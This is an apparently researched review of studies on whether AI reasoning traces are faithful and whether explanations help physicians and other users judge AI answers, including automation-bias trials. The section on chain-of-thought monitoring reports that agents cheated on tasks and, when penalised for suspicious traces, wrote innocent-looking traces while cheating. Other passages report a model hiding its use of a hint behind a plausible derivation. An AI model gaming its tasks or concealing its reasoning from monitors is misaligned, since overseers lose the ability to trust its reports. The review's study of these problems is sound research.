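If editing the text changes the answer, the model may simply have reacted to the edit. Researchers with access to the model's weights can avoid this problem by leaving the text unchanged and altering the activations, the numbers the model computes for each token at each layer.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, use the individual reasoning steps they write. The models had to follow chains of two to six made-up facts. For example, a prompt might state that Tarvo's teacher is Nelm, Nelm's teacher is Orrit and Pell's teacher is Sunt, and ask for the teacher of Tarvo's teacher. The model writes "Step 1: Nelm", then "Step 2: Orrit", and answers Orrit. In a second run, the prompt gives Tarvo's teacher as Pell, so the model writes "Step 1: Pell".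 The researchers then copy the activations at "Pell" into the first run at "Nelm", leaving the text of step 1 unchanged. If the answer changes from Orrit to Sunt, the model was using the content of that step.

| Share of steps where the answer changed as predicted | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| After copying activations | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| After editing the text | 88.2% | 67.6% |

For the larger model, copying the activations to a random position had the predicted effect only 11.3% of the time, so most of its written steps did carry the answer. The share of steps that did so stayed between 75% and 79% at every chain length. For the smaller model, it fell from 68.4% on chains of two facts to 29.7% on chains of six.

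Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text-editing tests overstate faithfulness. On matched items, the larger model scored 11.4 points higher on text editing than on activation copying. The gap was 20.2 points on the shortest chains, where the model did best and a reader would be least suspicious. Part of the gap may come from their activation-copying method. As a check, they copied activations for the underlying fact in the prompt, which should change nearly every answer but changed only 83%. A method with that limit would tend to fall short of the text-editing figure of 88.2% even if that figure were accurate.

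In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts shared between a model's direct answers and its answers after written reasoning. Five open models with up to 9 billion weights answered questions in maths, logic and science both ways. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's activations into thousands of components, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They noted which components were active in both runs at the point of answering, subtracted these from the direct run, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. A fall from 90% to 30% would count as 0.6.

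Removing the shared components had a large effect, while removing the same number of other components had almost none. This means the written reasoning and the direct answer drew on some of the same concepts, and those concepts mattered to the answer. But the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of the effect, since high overlap raised the chance of a large effect by only 8% over the baseline. Some of the influential concepts never appeared in the written reasoning. The experiment also left out every question on which the reasoning changed the answer, although those are the cases where a user would most want to know what the reasoning did.

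Within each model family, Wang and colleagues generally found larger effects in the larger model, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did. A difference in tests may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Lanham and colleagues. Cutting a trace short shows whether the model still needs the text, which a more capable model often doesn't, while changing activations shows whether the model uses what the text or the concept represents. A comparison between models of 1.7 and 9 billion weights is also weak evidence about the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

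### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought, on its own, is not an explanation. By their definition, a faithful trace has to meet four conditions:

- Each step makes a difference to the answer (causal relevance).
- The answer depends on the steps, and not on some unstated factor (causal dependence).
- The trace includes every critical factor (completeness).
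- The reasoning follows proper standards, such as those of logic or law (soundness).

The last condition is odd, because a model that reasons badly could still report its reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues concede this and do not treat the condition as strict.

Barez and colleagues argue that traces have failed these conditions in many experiments, and that the failures have a lasting cause. A language model computes many things in parallel, while a trace describes a single sequence of steps. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer as a fact, recognise 24 from the eight times table and carry out the division, all at the same time. A written account will usually describe only one of these. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for this comes from small models.

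They also had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and it classified 21.7% as still relying on the assumption that traces reflect a model's computation. The share was 14 of 35 among papers on medical AI and 3 of 13 among those on law and finance.

The main reply is that an imperfect trace can still be useful evidence. On a hard problem, a model may need to write out intermediate steps to reach the answer, which makes the trace part of the computation. Baker and colleagues found that traces could reveal when AI agents were cheating on their tasks. A supervisor looking for misconduct doesn't need complete traces, as long as they show some of it. This evidence may disappear if developers penalise suspicious traces during training. Models trained this way learned to write innocent-looking traces and went on cheating.

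A reason can also be useful without matching how the model reached its answer. A model might reach a diagnosis by matching the case to similar ones in its training data, then justify it with textbook medicine. The doctor can still check the textbook argument. In the first version of their paper, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave a similar example from law, in which a model finds precedents by a shortcut but explains them through standard legal principles. They warn that such explanations can lead people to trust them too much and can hide systematic errors.

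The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Barez and colleagues do not require a trace to describe every computation, and they recommend that people keep using traces for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful. The main remaining dispute is whether a hint omitted from the trace counts as a critical factor, and it seems that it should if it changed the answer.

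A trace helps a professional find errors more than it helps rule them out. If a physician finds the wrong patient weight in the trace, she should distrust the dose, even though the model may have used the correct weight to calculate it. If she finds no error, she learns much less, because the hint experiments show that a sensible-looking trace can omit what decided the answer.

Some people object that this standard is too strict, since doctors and lawyers also rationalise. Barez and colleagues answer that others can check a person's account against documents and credentials, that training can push a model to keep its real objectives out of the text, and that researchers may examine a model's activations in ways that would be wrong with a human mind. Examining activations is little help to a lawyer who has no access to them. Checking documents is more useful, but the case for checking the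 model's answer against them is at least as strong as the case for checking its reasoning trace.

### What research on internals can offer for one answer

Researchers have explained a few individual answers by examining a model's internal computations. They found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying, the method taught in school. In another case, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model's written reasoning looked like a normal derivation, but the internal analysis showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that led to 4.

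In both cases, the analysis exposed a false explanation that a reader could not have detected. Developers now use related tools on much stronger models. According to akulakov's blog post *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning*, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that one such tool had detected considerations inside a model that did not appear in the model's reasoning trace.

A physician with an ordinary chatbot account cannot get this kind of analysis for her own question, because the account does not give her the model's activations. A hospital that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could record them, but it would also need specialists to interpret them. Barez and colleagues report that the most detailed methods take a lot of computing power and do not scale to the most advanced models. Methods that need less computing power give only a coarse picture, or find a correlation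 without showing that it influenced the answer. Most methods also examine one token at a time, although a reasoning step usually spans many, and can be applied only after the model has answered.

Some researchers are trying to build models that are easier to understand from the start, for example by setting most of the weights to zero so that the remaining connections form small circuits that people can trace. These models perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size, and they would have to be far larger to match today's chatbots, which is not yet practical.

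Professionals today can use general findings from this research. For example, a model's account of its own arithmetic can be wrong, which is a reason to redo a dose calculation instead of asking the chatbot how it got the answer.

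## Do explanations help users tell right answers from wrong ones?

A physician who reads a chatbot's reasons for a dose may become more willing to prescribe it. This helps her patients only if the reasons increase her willingness more when the dose is right than when it is wrong. If explanations make every answer more convincing, she will rely on the tool more without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

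Explanations can raise a user's overall accuracy without helping her tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a tool answers 100 questions, 90 of them correctly, and a user accepts 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. She accepts 54 right answers and rejects 4 wrong ones, making 58 correct judgements. If explanations raise both acceptance rates to 80%, she makes 74 correct judgements (72 and 2). Her accuracy rises by 16 points, but she still accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and she now accepts eight of the ten wrong answers instead of six. If the tool were right only half the time, the same explanations would leave her accuracy at 50%.

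### Measuring reliance

Some measures only describe how far people follow advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives two examples. Switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to the tool's, and weight of advice is what fraction of the way they move a numerical answer towards the tool's. A physician who first thinks of a 2 gram dose, sees a recommendation of 1 gram and settles on 1.25 has a weight of advice of 0.75, whether or not 1 gram is the right dose.

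Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so researchers need a separate rate for each. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two such measures, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas. Both require people to answer before they see the tool's answer. For example, a physician might answer 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a drug is safe for a patient, see the tool's answer to each, and then give a final answer.

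| Physician's first answer | Tool's answer | Questions | Final answers that match the tool's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which she switched to the tool's answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the tool was right. Here it is 15/20, or 75%.
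- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she kept her own answer, out of those where she was right at first and the tool was wrong. Here it is 12/20, or 60%.
- False trust, a measure that Palod and colleagues use, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. She accepted 83 answers, 18 of them wrong, which gives 22%.

Working alone, the physician and the tool each answer 70 questions correctly, but with the tool she answers 77 correctly (50 + 15 + 12). *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this complementary performance, meaning the person and the tool together do better than either alone.

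Each measure can be misleading on its own. If the physician always followed the tool, her relative AI reliance would be 100%, but her relative self-reliance would be zero. If she ignored it, her final answers would still match the tool's on 60 questions, ten of them wrong, so her false trust would fall to 17%. But she would get only 70 questions right instead of 77. False trust also depends on the tool's accuracy. A user who accepts every answer has a false trust rate of 10% if the tool is right 90% of the time and 50% if it is right half the time.

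The two relative measures also leave out the 60 questions on which the physician and the tool agreed from the start, because agreeing with the tool doesn't show whether she relied on it. She got ten of those wrong, with no disagreement to alert her. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, notes that there is still little research on how valid they are across different fields.

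Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and the tool gives the same advice about both, but only one repays. Judging by outcomes would mean that the banker should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, although nothing distinguished them. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the banker relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the tool or the banker's own judgment. By that standard, a person who is right 60% of the time is sensible to defer to a tool that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the tool turns out to be wrong.

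They also show that perfect reliance does not guarantee good decisions. If a tool is right 10% of the time and two people can always tell when it is right, the one who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82% with the tool (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), while the one who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%. Experiments on reliance should therefore also report the accuracy of the final decisions.

### Scoring the justification itself

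In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a score for the justifications that models write. A rater first judges whether an answer is right without seeing the justification. The same rater or another one then judges the answer with the justification. The initial judgement sorts the answers into four cells:

| | Rater accepts the answer without the justification | Rater rejects it |
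|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |
| Answer is right | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |

For each cell, v is the share of answers that raters judge correctly once they have read the justification. The balanced verifiability score is the average of the four:

v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

A reader who accepts every answer after reading the justification is correct on all the right answers and mistaken on all the wrong ones, so the four cells are 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the score is 0.5. A reader who rejects every answer also scores 0.5, as does one who ignores the justifications and keeps her first verdicts. A reader scores higher only if the justifications correct a larger share of her mistaken first verdicts than they spoil of her correct ones, with the shares averaged across cells. If the cells were not weighted equally, a reader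 who accepted every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time would score 0.9.

Zhu and colleagues scored seven models on 200 questions from each of five sets, two in maths and three on factual knowledge. Nearly all the ratings came from three small language models, not from people. More accurate models tended to score lower, and the difference was mostly in the cells for wrong answers. On primary-school maths problems, for example, two of the models compare as follows:

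| | Tulu 3.1 (8 billion weights) | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 88.2% | 95.9% |
| v_FP | 0.506 | 0.073 |
| v_TN | 0.768 | 0.263 |
| v_FN | 0.898 | 0.950 |
| v_TP | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| v_bal | 0.788 | 0.569 |

When raters saw DeepSeek-V3's justifications, they accepted about three quarters of the wrong answers they had rejected without them. One exception to the pattern was Llama 4 Maverick, which solved 90.3% of a set of competition maths problems and had the highest verifiability of the seven models on that set, at 0.833.

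This evidence is weaker than it looks because half the score depends on the model's wrong answers, and an accurate model gives few of them. DeepSeek-V3 got about eight of the 200 primary-school problems wrong, and only three of the competition problems. A strong model's remaining errors are also likely to be on harder questions, where raters would struggle whatever justification they saw. And raters could reason briefly before judging an answer alone but had to respond immediately when they saw the justification, so the justification was not the only difference between the two judgements.

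Zhu and colleagues also conclude that training after pre-training does not consistently improve verifiability, but their own figures are more favourable. They followed two small models through training on four sets of questions, and the final version scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher than the pre-trained one in all eight comparisons. The gains came mainly from right answers. For wrong answers that raters had rejected at first, the score fell in all eight. Training seems to have made the models better at defending their answers, including some of the wrong ones.

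To check the ratings against human judgement, the researchers asked 19 students to judge 16 competition maths answers each, half with justifications and half without. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, which is too small to show that justifications did harm. The students had passed a maths test to take part and could often work out the answer themselves. Justifications raised the accuracy of language-model raters from 55.0% to 84.8% when the raters had to respond without reasoning first.

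Zhu and colleagues describe the agreement between the students and the language-model raters as high. It was about 0.5 in the settings they chose for the main experiments, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is reasonable evidence for using such raters to compare models on maths, but weak evidence that they can predict what a physician or a lawyer would accept.

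The researchers then made the justifications more structured, more formal or shorter, but none of these changes reliably helped. Rewording only the model's least confident justifications to sound uncertain was no better than rewording all of them that way. Two methods that added information did raise the score. For maths, a model compared the justification with other answers to the same question and pointed out disagreements, which added 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the errors, which added 0.03 to 0.09. A physician can imitate the maths method by asking the same dosing question in several new chats. Different answers show that at least one dose is wrong, but the chats could also all give the same wrong dose.

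### Five ways to present the same answer

Palod and colleagues tested the explanations that chatbot users see. They recruited 125 high-school graduates who knew some science but mostly could not solve problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions: the answer alone, or the answer with the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

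The share of wrong answers that people accepted, W, follows from the reported accuracy, A, and the reported share of right answers accepted, R. Half the answers were wrong, so A is the average of R and the share of wrong answers rejected, 1 − W. This means W = 1 + R − 2A. When people saw only the answer, W was 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533.

| What people saw | False trust | Right answers accepted | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted (derived) |
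|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 47.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| Argument for | 43.9% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 40.9% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 43.6% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52.2% |
| Full trace | 41.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55.2% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In their table, however, false trust was highest with the answer alone. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge.

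The warning about one-sided arguments is partly right. People who read an argument for the answer accepted 5 percentage points more of the wrong answers, but also 14 points more of the right ones, so they judged better overall. Calling such arguments "persuasive but not informative" is therefore too strong. The evidence for the warning is weaker still for full traces. The derived share of wrong answers accepted is 2 points higher than with the answer alone, but a separate table in the paper reports this share directly and shows no increase (54.0% with traces, 54.2% with the answer alone).

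People who saw summaries accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. This contradicts the claim that summaries hinder people in spotting errors, and the claim that arguments for and against were the only format to improve both rates. Arguments for and against did produce the lowest false trust and the fewest wrong answers accepted, though the full trace matched them on accuracy. But only 6 points separated arguments for and against from the answer alone, and with about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each condition, chance could easily produce a gap of ten points.

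The paper explains the success of two-sided arguments by comparing them to peer review, where an editor weighs a paper's strengths against its weaknesses, but it does not test this explanation. One possible reason is that an objection to a wrong answer can identify the actual mistake, while an objection to a right answer has to be hypothetical. In the paper's example, the case against a correct answer to a calculus problem is that someone might mishandle a substitution or get a sign wrong, and a reader can see that these are only possibilities. But some of the effect may be general caution, since adding the case against to a one-sided argument lowered acceptance of right answers by 7 points, as well as wrong answers by about 12.

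Participants were poor judges of which explanations helped them. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full trace, even though a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the argument afterwards. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

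The best format may also depend on what the reader already knows. Participants were right in 80.0% of judgements with the answer alone, and 61.5% with arguments for and against, on problems they said they could answer immediately. On problems they said they could not solve, they were right in 46.7% with the answer alone and 56.7% with the arguments. These groups are small, but the results suggest that specialists could gain less from an explanation than people working outside their field.

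### When users can look at the evidence

A user who can open a source can check an answer against something other than the model's reasoning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions each and showed them an invented chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

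| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the chatbot's answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations led people to accept more answers of both kinds, while sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People opened a source only about a quarter of the time. When the chatbot was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly in 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. However, the people who opened sources may already have been more careful, and the sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources chatbots give. Citations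 may not have the same effect on physicians.

People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. One contradictory answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Contradictions help only readers who notice them, and Kim and colleagues expect them to be harder to notice in long or specialised text.

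The best display also depends on how often the tool is right. On these figures, people make more correct decisions with sources alone than with sources and an explanation only if the tool is right less than about 57% of the time. If the tool is right 90% of the time, people would be correct in 69% of cases with sources alone, 74% with both, and 90% if they accepted every answer. Per 100 answers from this tool, people who saw only sources would reject about 24 right answers to catch about three wrong ones. That could be worthwhile if looking up a rejected answer takes a minute and accepting a wrong one would poison a patient.

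People were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones in an experiment that put the evidence on the same screen as the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people a language model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research, and they could open two documents with a click. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones.

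The kind of explanation made no significant difference. People used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when the model gave reasons for its verdict, 32.1% when it gave reasons for its uncertainty, and 35.5% when it gave only the verdict and a percentage for its certainty. Participants who got no explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%, against 55% and 57% in the other two groups). People who trusted the system more also relied less on the evidence.

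Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence enabled people to judge the verdicts successfully. This is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group without that access. Rejecting a verdict was also easier than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because participants only had to ask for more research, not commit to the opposite answer. Participants in both experiments were members of the public, and physicians judging cases in their own field may behave differently.

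### Explanations that make checking easier

Before chatbots became common, researchers were already finding that explanations make people more likely to agree with AI, whether or not it is right. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported this in 2021 from experiments in which people used AI for tasks such as deciding whether a review was positive. According to Fok and Weld, people and AI together did better than either alone, but this was also true when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The explanations may therefore have contributed nothing to this improvement.

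Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. In one of their examples, a person has to say whether there is a way through a maze. If the AI only answers "yes", she can trust it, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws a path, she can check whether the path crosses a wall, which takes far less time than finding one. She can then use the AI's correct solutions and spend her effort on the mazes where it failed. This can make the pair better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

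In support, they list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. People and AI together outperformed either alone in all five comparisons where the explanation made checking possible, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, which include both of Bansal's tasks, recommendations with confidence scores were enough to produce the same result.

Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, and they did so after the results were known. If they counted an explanation as checkable partly because it had worked, their thesis would be circular. But they also make a testable prediction. If an AI is asked which of a maze's three exits is nearest, showing the shortest path to each exit should help a person check its answer, but showing only the path to the AI's chosen exit should not help much, because the person still has to find the shortest paths to the other two.

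They argue that an explanation doesn't help people judge an answer if it only shows which words or facts influenced the AI. The AI can be wrong for a reason that sounds sensible, so the person may not notice the error. It can also be right for a bad reason, and the person then rejects a correct answer or, at best, has to solve the problem from scratch. An explanation can help even if it doesn't reflect how the AI reached its answer. For example, a path through a maze is just as useful if the AI guessed the answer first and drew the path afterward.

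Much of the newer evidence fits the thesis. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, changing the style of a justification had little effect, while adding the results of a check helped. Kim and colleagues' explanations contained contradictions that readers could check with simple arithmetic. Palod and colleagues' results fit less well, because people who mostly could not solve the problems still judged answers somewhat better with a trace or with arguments for and against. They may have been able to check a few of the steps, and Fok and Weld allow for partial checking. But if any improvement counts as evidence of partial checking, no experiment could contradict the thesis. To test it, researchers would need to measure separately how much easier each explanation makes it to check the answer.

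The thesis also implies that explanations will help far more with some professional questions than with others. A physician can look up a dose and a lawyer can look up a filing deadline, but neither can look up whether a particular patient will survive an operation or a particular defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on events that have not happened yet. An explanation of such a prediction can expose a wrong fact or a bad argument, but it cannot show that the prediction is right.

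## How do professionals behave when the tool is wrong?

Most of the people who judged AI answers in the experiments on explanations were students or members of the public. Physicians and lawyers know much more about the questions they ask a tool, so they may recognise a wrong answer without looking anything up. Many medical staff did so in trials, but wrong advice usually still lowered their accuracy. Some trials also suggest the opposite problem, that physicians make too little use of a tool when it is right.

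### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by prescribing the dose a chatbot recommends although the drug's label gives a different one. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a physician who asks a chatbot about a dose may overlook the patient's allergy to the drug if the answer contains no allergy warning.

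*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both in 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degrees. The students prescribed medicines for nine invented patients, using software that could warn them about unsafe prescriptions. Each patient's list contained one unsafe prescription. The software flagged it for three patients, missed it and flagged a safe medicine instead for another three, and gave no alerts for the remaining three.

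| Alerts | Students missed the unsafe prescription | Students withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students did much worse with wrong alerts than with no alerts, even though the researchers had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check the software's built-in drug reference. Failing to check is only part of the problem, since Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some people opened all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

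### Physicians with a flawed ChatGPT

The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their ordinary reference sources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o.

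Half the physicians got ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The main score covered the diagnoses each physician considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
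|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 62%, which is 28 percentage points lower than the roughly 90% with unaltered advice. According to NEJM Clinician, a publication that summarises research for doctors, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The errors couldn't mislead participants who didn't consult it, so they probably reduced accuracy by more than 28 points among those who did.

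The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it cannot separate the effect of getting wrong advice from the effect of losing correct advice. Only being swayed by the wrong advice is automation bias, but losing the correct advice could also matter a great deal. In another Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians scored 42.6% with conventional resources and 71.4% when they could also use a language model. The two trials may have used different cases and physicians, so these scores are only a rough guide.

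The trial also made ChatGPT wrong in half the cases, so physicians may have become more careful after they spotted the first error. A tool that is wrong once in 50 answers gives them less reason to stay alert.

### Biased models and heatmaps

An older experiment did measure how clinicians performed alone. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 US hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. The clinicians judged two cases alone and six with ratings from an AI model built for this task.

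For three of the six, the researchers used models that they had deliberately trained to be biased. One rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which marked the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. Working alone, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate, and the AI changed this as follows:

| | Rating alone | Rating with heatmap |
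|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. Based on the results without heatmaps, clinicians would do better with no tool once about one in five of its ratings was biased.

Some of these heatmaps exposed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a heatmap that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. That explanation was faithful, but it still didn't restore the clinicians' accuracy. Jabbour explains that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap shows.

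Experienced doctors did better in a more recent experiment by Orson Xu and colleagues, described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026). Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Lay people's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

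It is not clear why Jabbour's clinicians were easier to mislead, but they were fairly young (median age 34) and their task was different. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. But it also cites a study of 223 healthcare professionals whose accuracy fell well below their unaided level when the AI was wrong, so being a professional is not enough protection against wrong output.

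### Time pressure, effort and attitude

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether time pressure makes people rely on AI. In the study, 28 pathology staff, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with predictions from an AI model built for the task. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

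The final estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, an effect psychologists call anchoring. For a given first estimate, each extra point in the AI's prediction raised the final estimate by 0.44 points on average. If the AI predicted 40% instead of 20%, the final estimate would be about 9 points higher. The average increase per point was 0.41 points without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

Anchoring can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually gives a better one. The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But people also shifted their estimates towards predictions that were worse than their own first estimates, though less strongly.

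One common kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), someone who had been on the right side of this threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points, compared with 19.4), but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

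The 7% is hard to interpret. It is a share of all the estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so wrong predictions must have misled people at a higher rate. But no group repeated the task without AI, and estimates of tumour cells vary so much that some would have crossed the threshold anyway.

The evidence on effort is also mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an answer gets harder to check. Lyell and colleagues found no such effect when they gave students longer cases with more medicines or interrupted them. But looking up one flagged medicine takes about as long in a long case as in a short one, so the longer cases may not have been a good test.

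Attitude to the AI also seems to matter. In the pathology experiment, people with more experience relied less on the predictions, and people who felt more confident in their AI-assisted estimates relied on them more. That confidence may result from following the AI rather than cause it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a chatbot. With the chatbot, they became more confident, even when they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Physicians therefore can't treat their own confidence as a sign that the tool has not misled them.

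### When physicians don't benefit from good advice

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a late 2023 experiment in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work on up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

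Physicians ignoring good advice is only one possible explanation for this result. The researchers refined the prompt used when GPT-4 worked alone over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own prompts and may have got worse answers. The scoring also gave no points for blanks in a form that asked for evidence for and against each of three diagnoses. This favours a model that fills in every box over a physician with ten minutes per case.

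Rosbach and colleagues describe their participants as unwilling to accept the tool's predictions that contradicted their first estimates, whether or not the predictions were right. This reluctance was easier to see because the researchers had both a first and a final estimate from each person.

Later trials have been more favourable to physicians who use AI. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, report that in meta-analyses from 2026, clinicians with language models outperformed those without them on several measures of diagnosis, though the effects varied and the risk of publication bias was substantial. A different meta-analysis, of 106 experiments, found that working together improved results when people were better than the model and made them worse when the model was better, according to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service.

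### Less reliance or better reliance

A remedy for automation bias, like an explanation, can change how often people follow a tool without making them better at choosing when to follow it. Suppose a physician and a tool disagree about 100 cases, and the tool is right in 70 and the physician in 30. The table shows what happens when she switches to the tool's answer more or less often.

| | Switches when the tool is right | Switches when it is wrong | Correct final answers |
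|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 60% | 60% | 54 |
| Less reliance | 40% | 40% | 46 |
| Better discrimination | 60% | 20% | 66 |

If the tool were right in only 30 of the 100 disagreements, relying on it less would raise her correct answers from 46 to 54. General wariness therefore helps only when the tool is wrong in most of the disagreements. A hospital that wants to warn its staff about a chatbot should first find out whether the staff or the chatbot is usually right when they disagree.

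### Answering first

A common proposal is for professionals to record their own answer before they see the tool's. Xu and colleagues' experiment suggests that this reduces reliance on the tool, since even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first.

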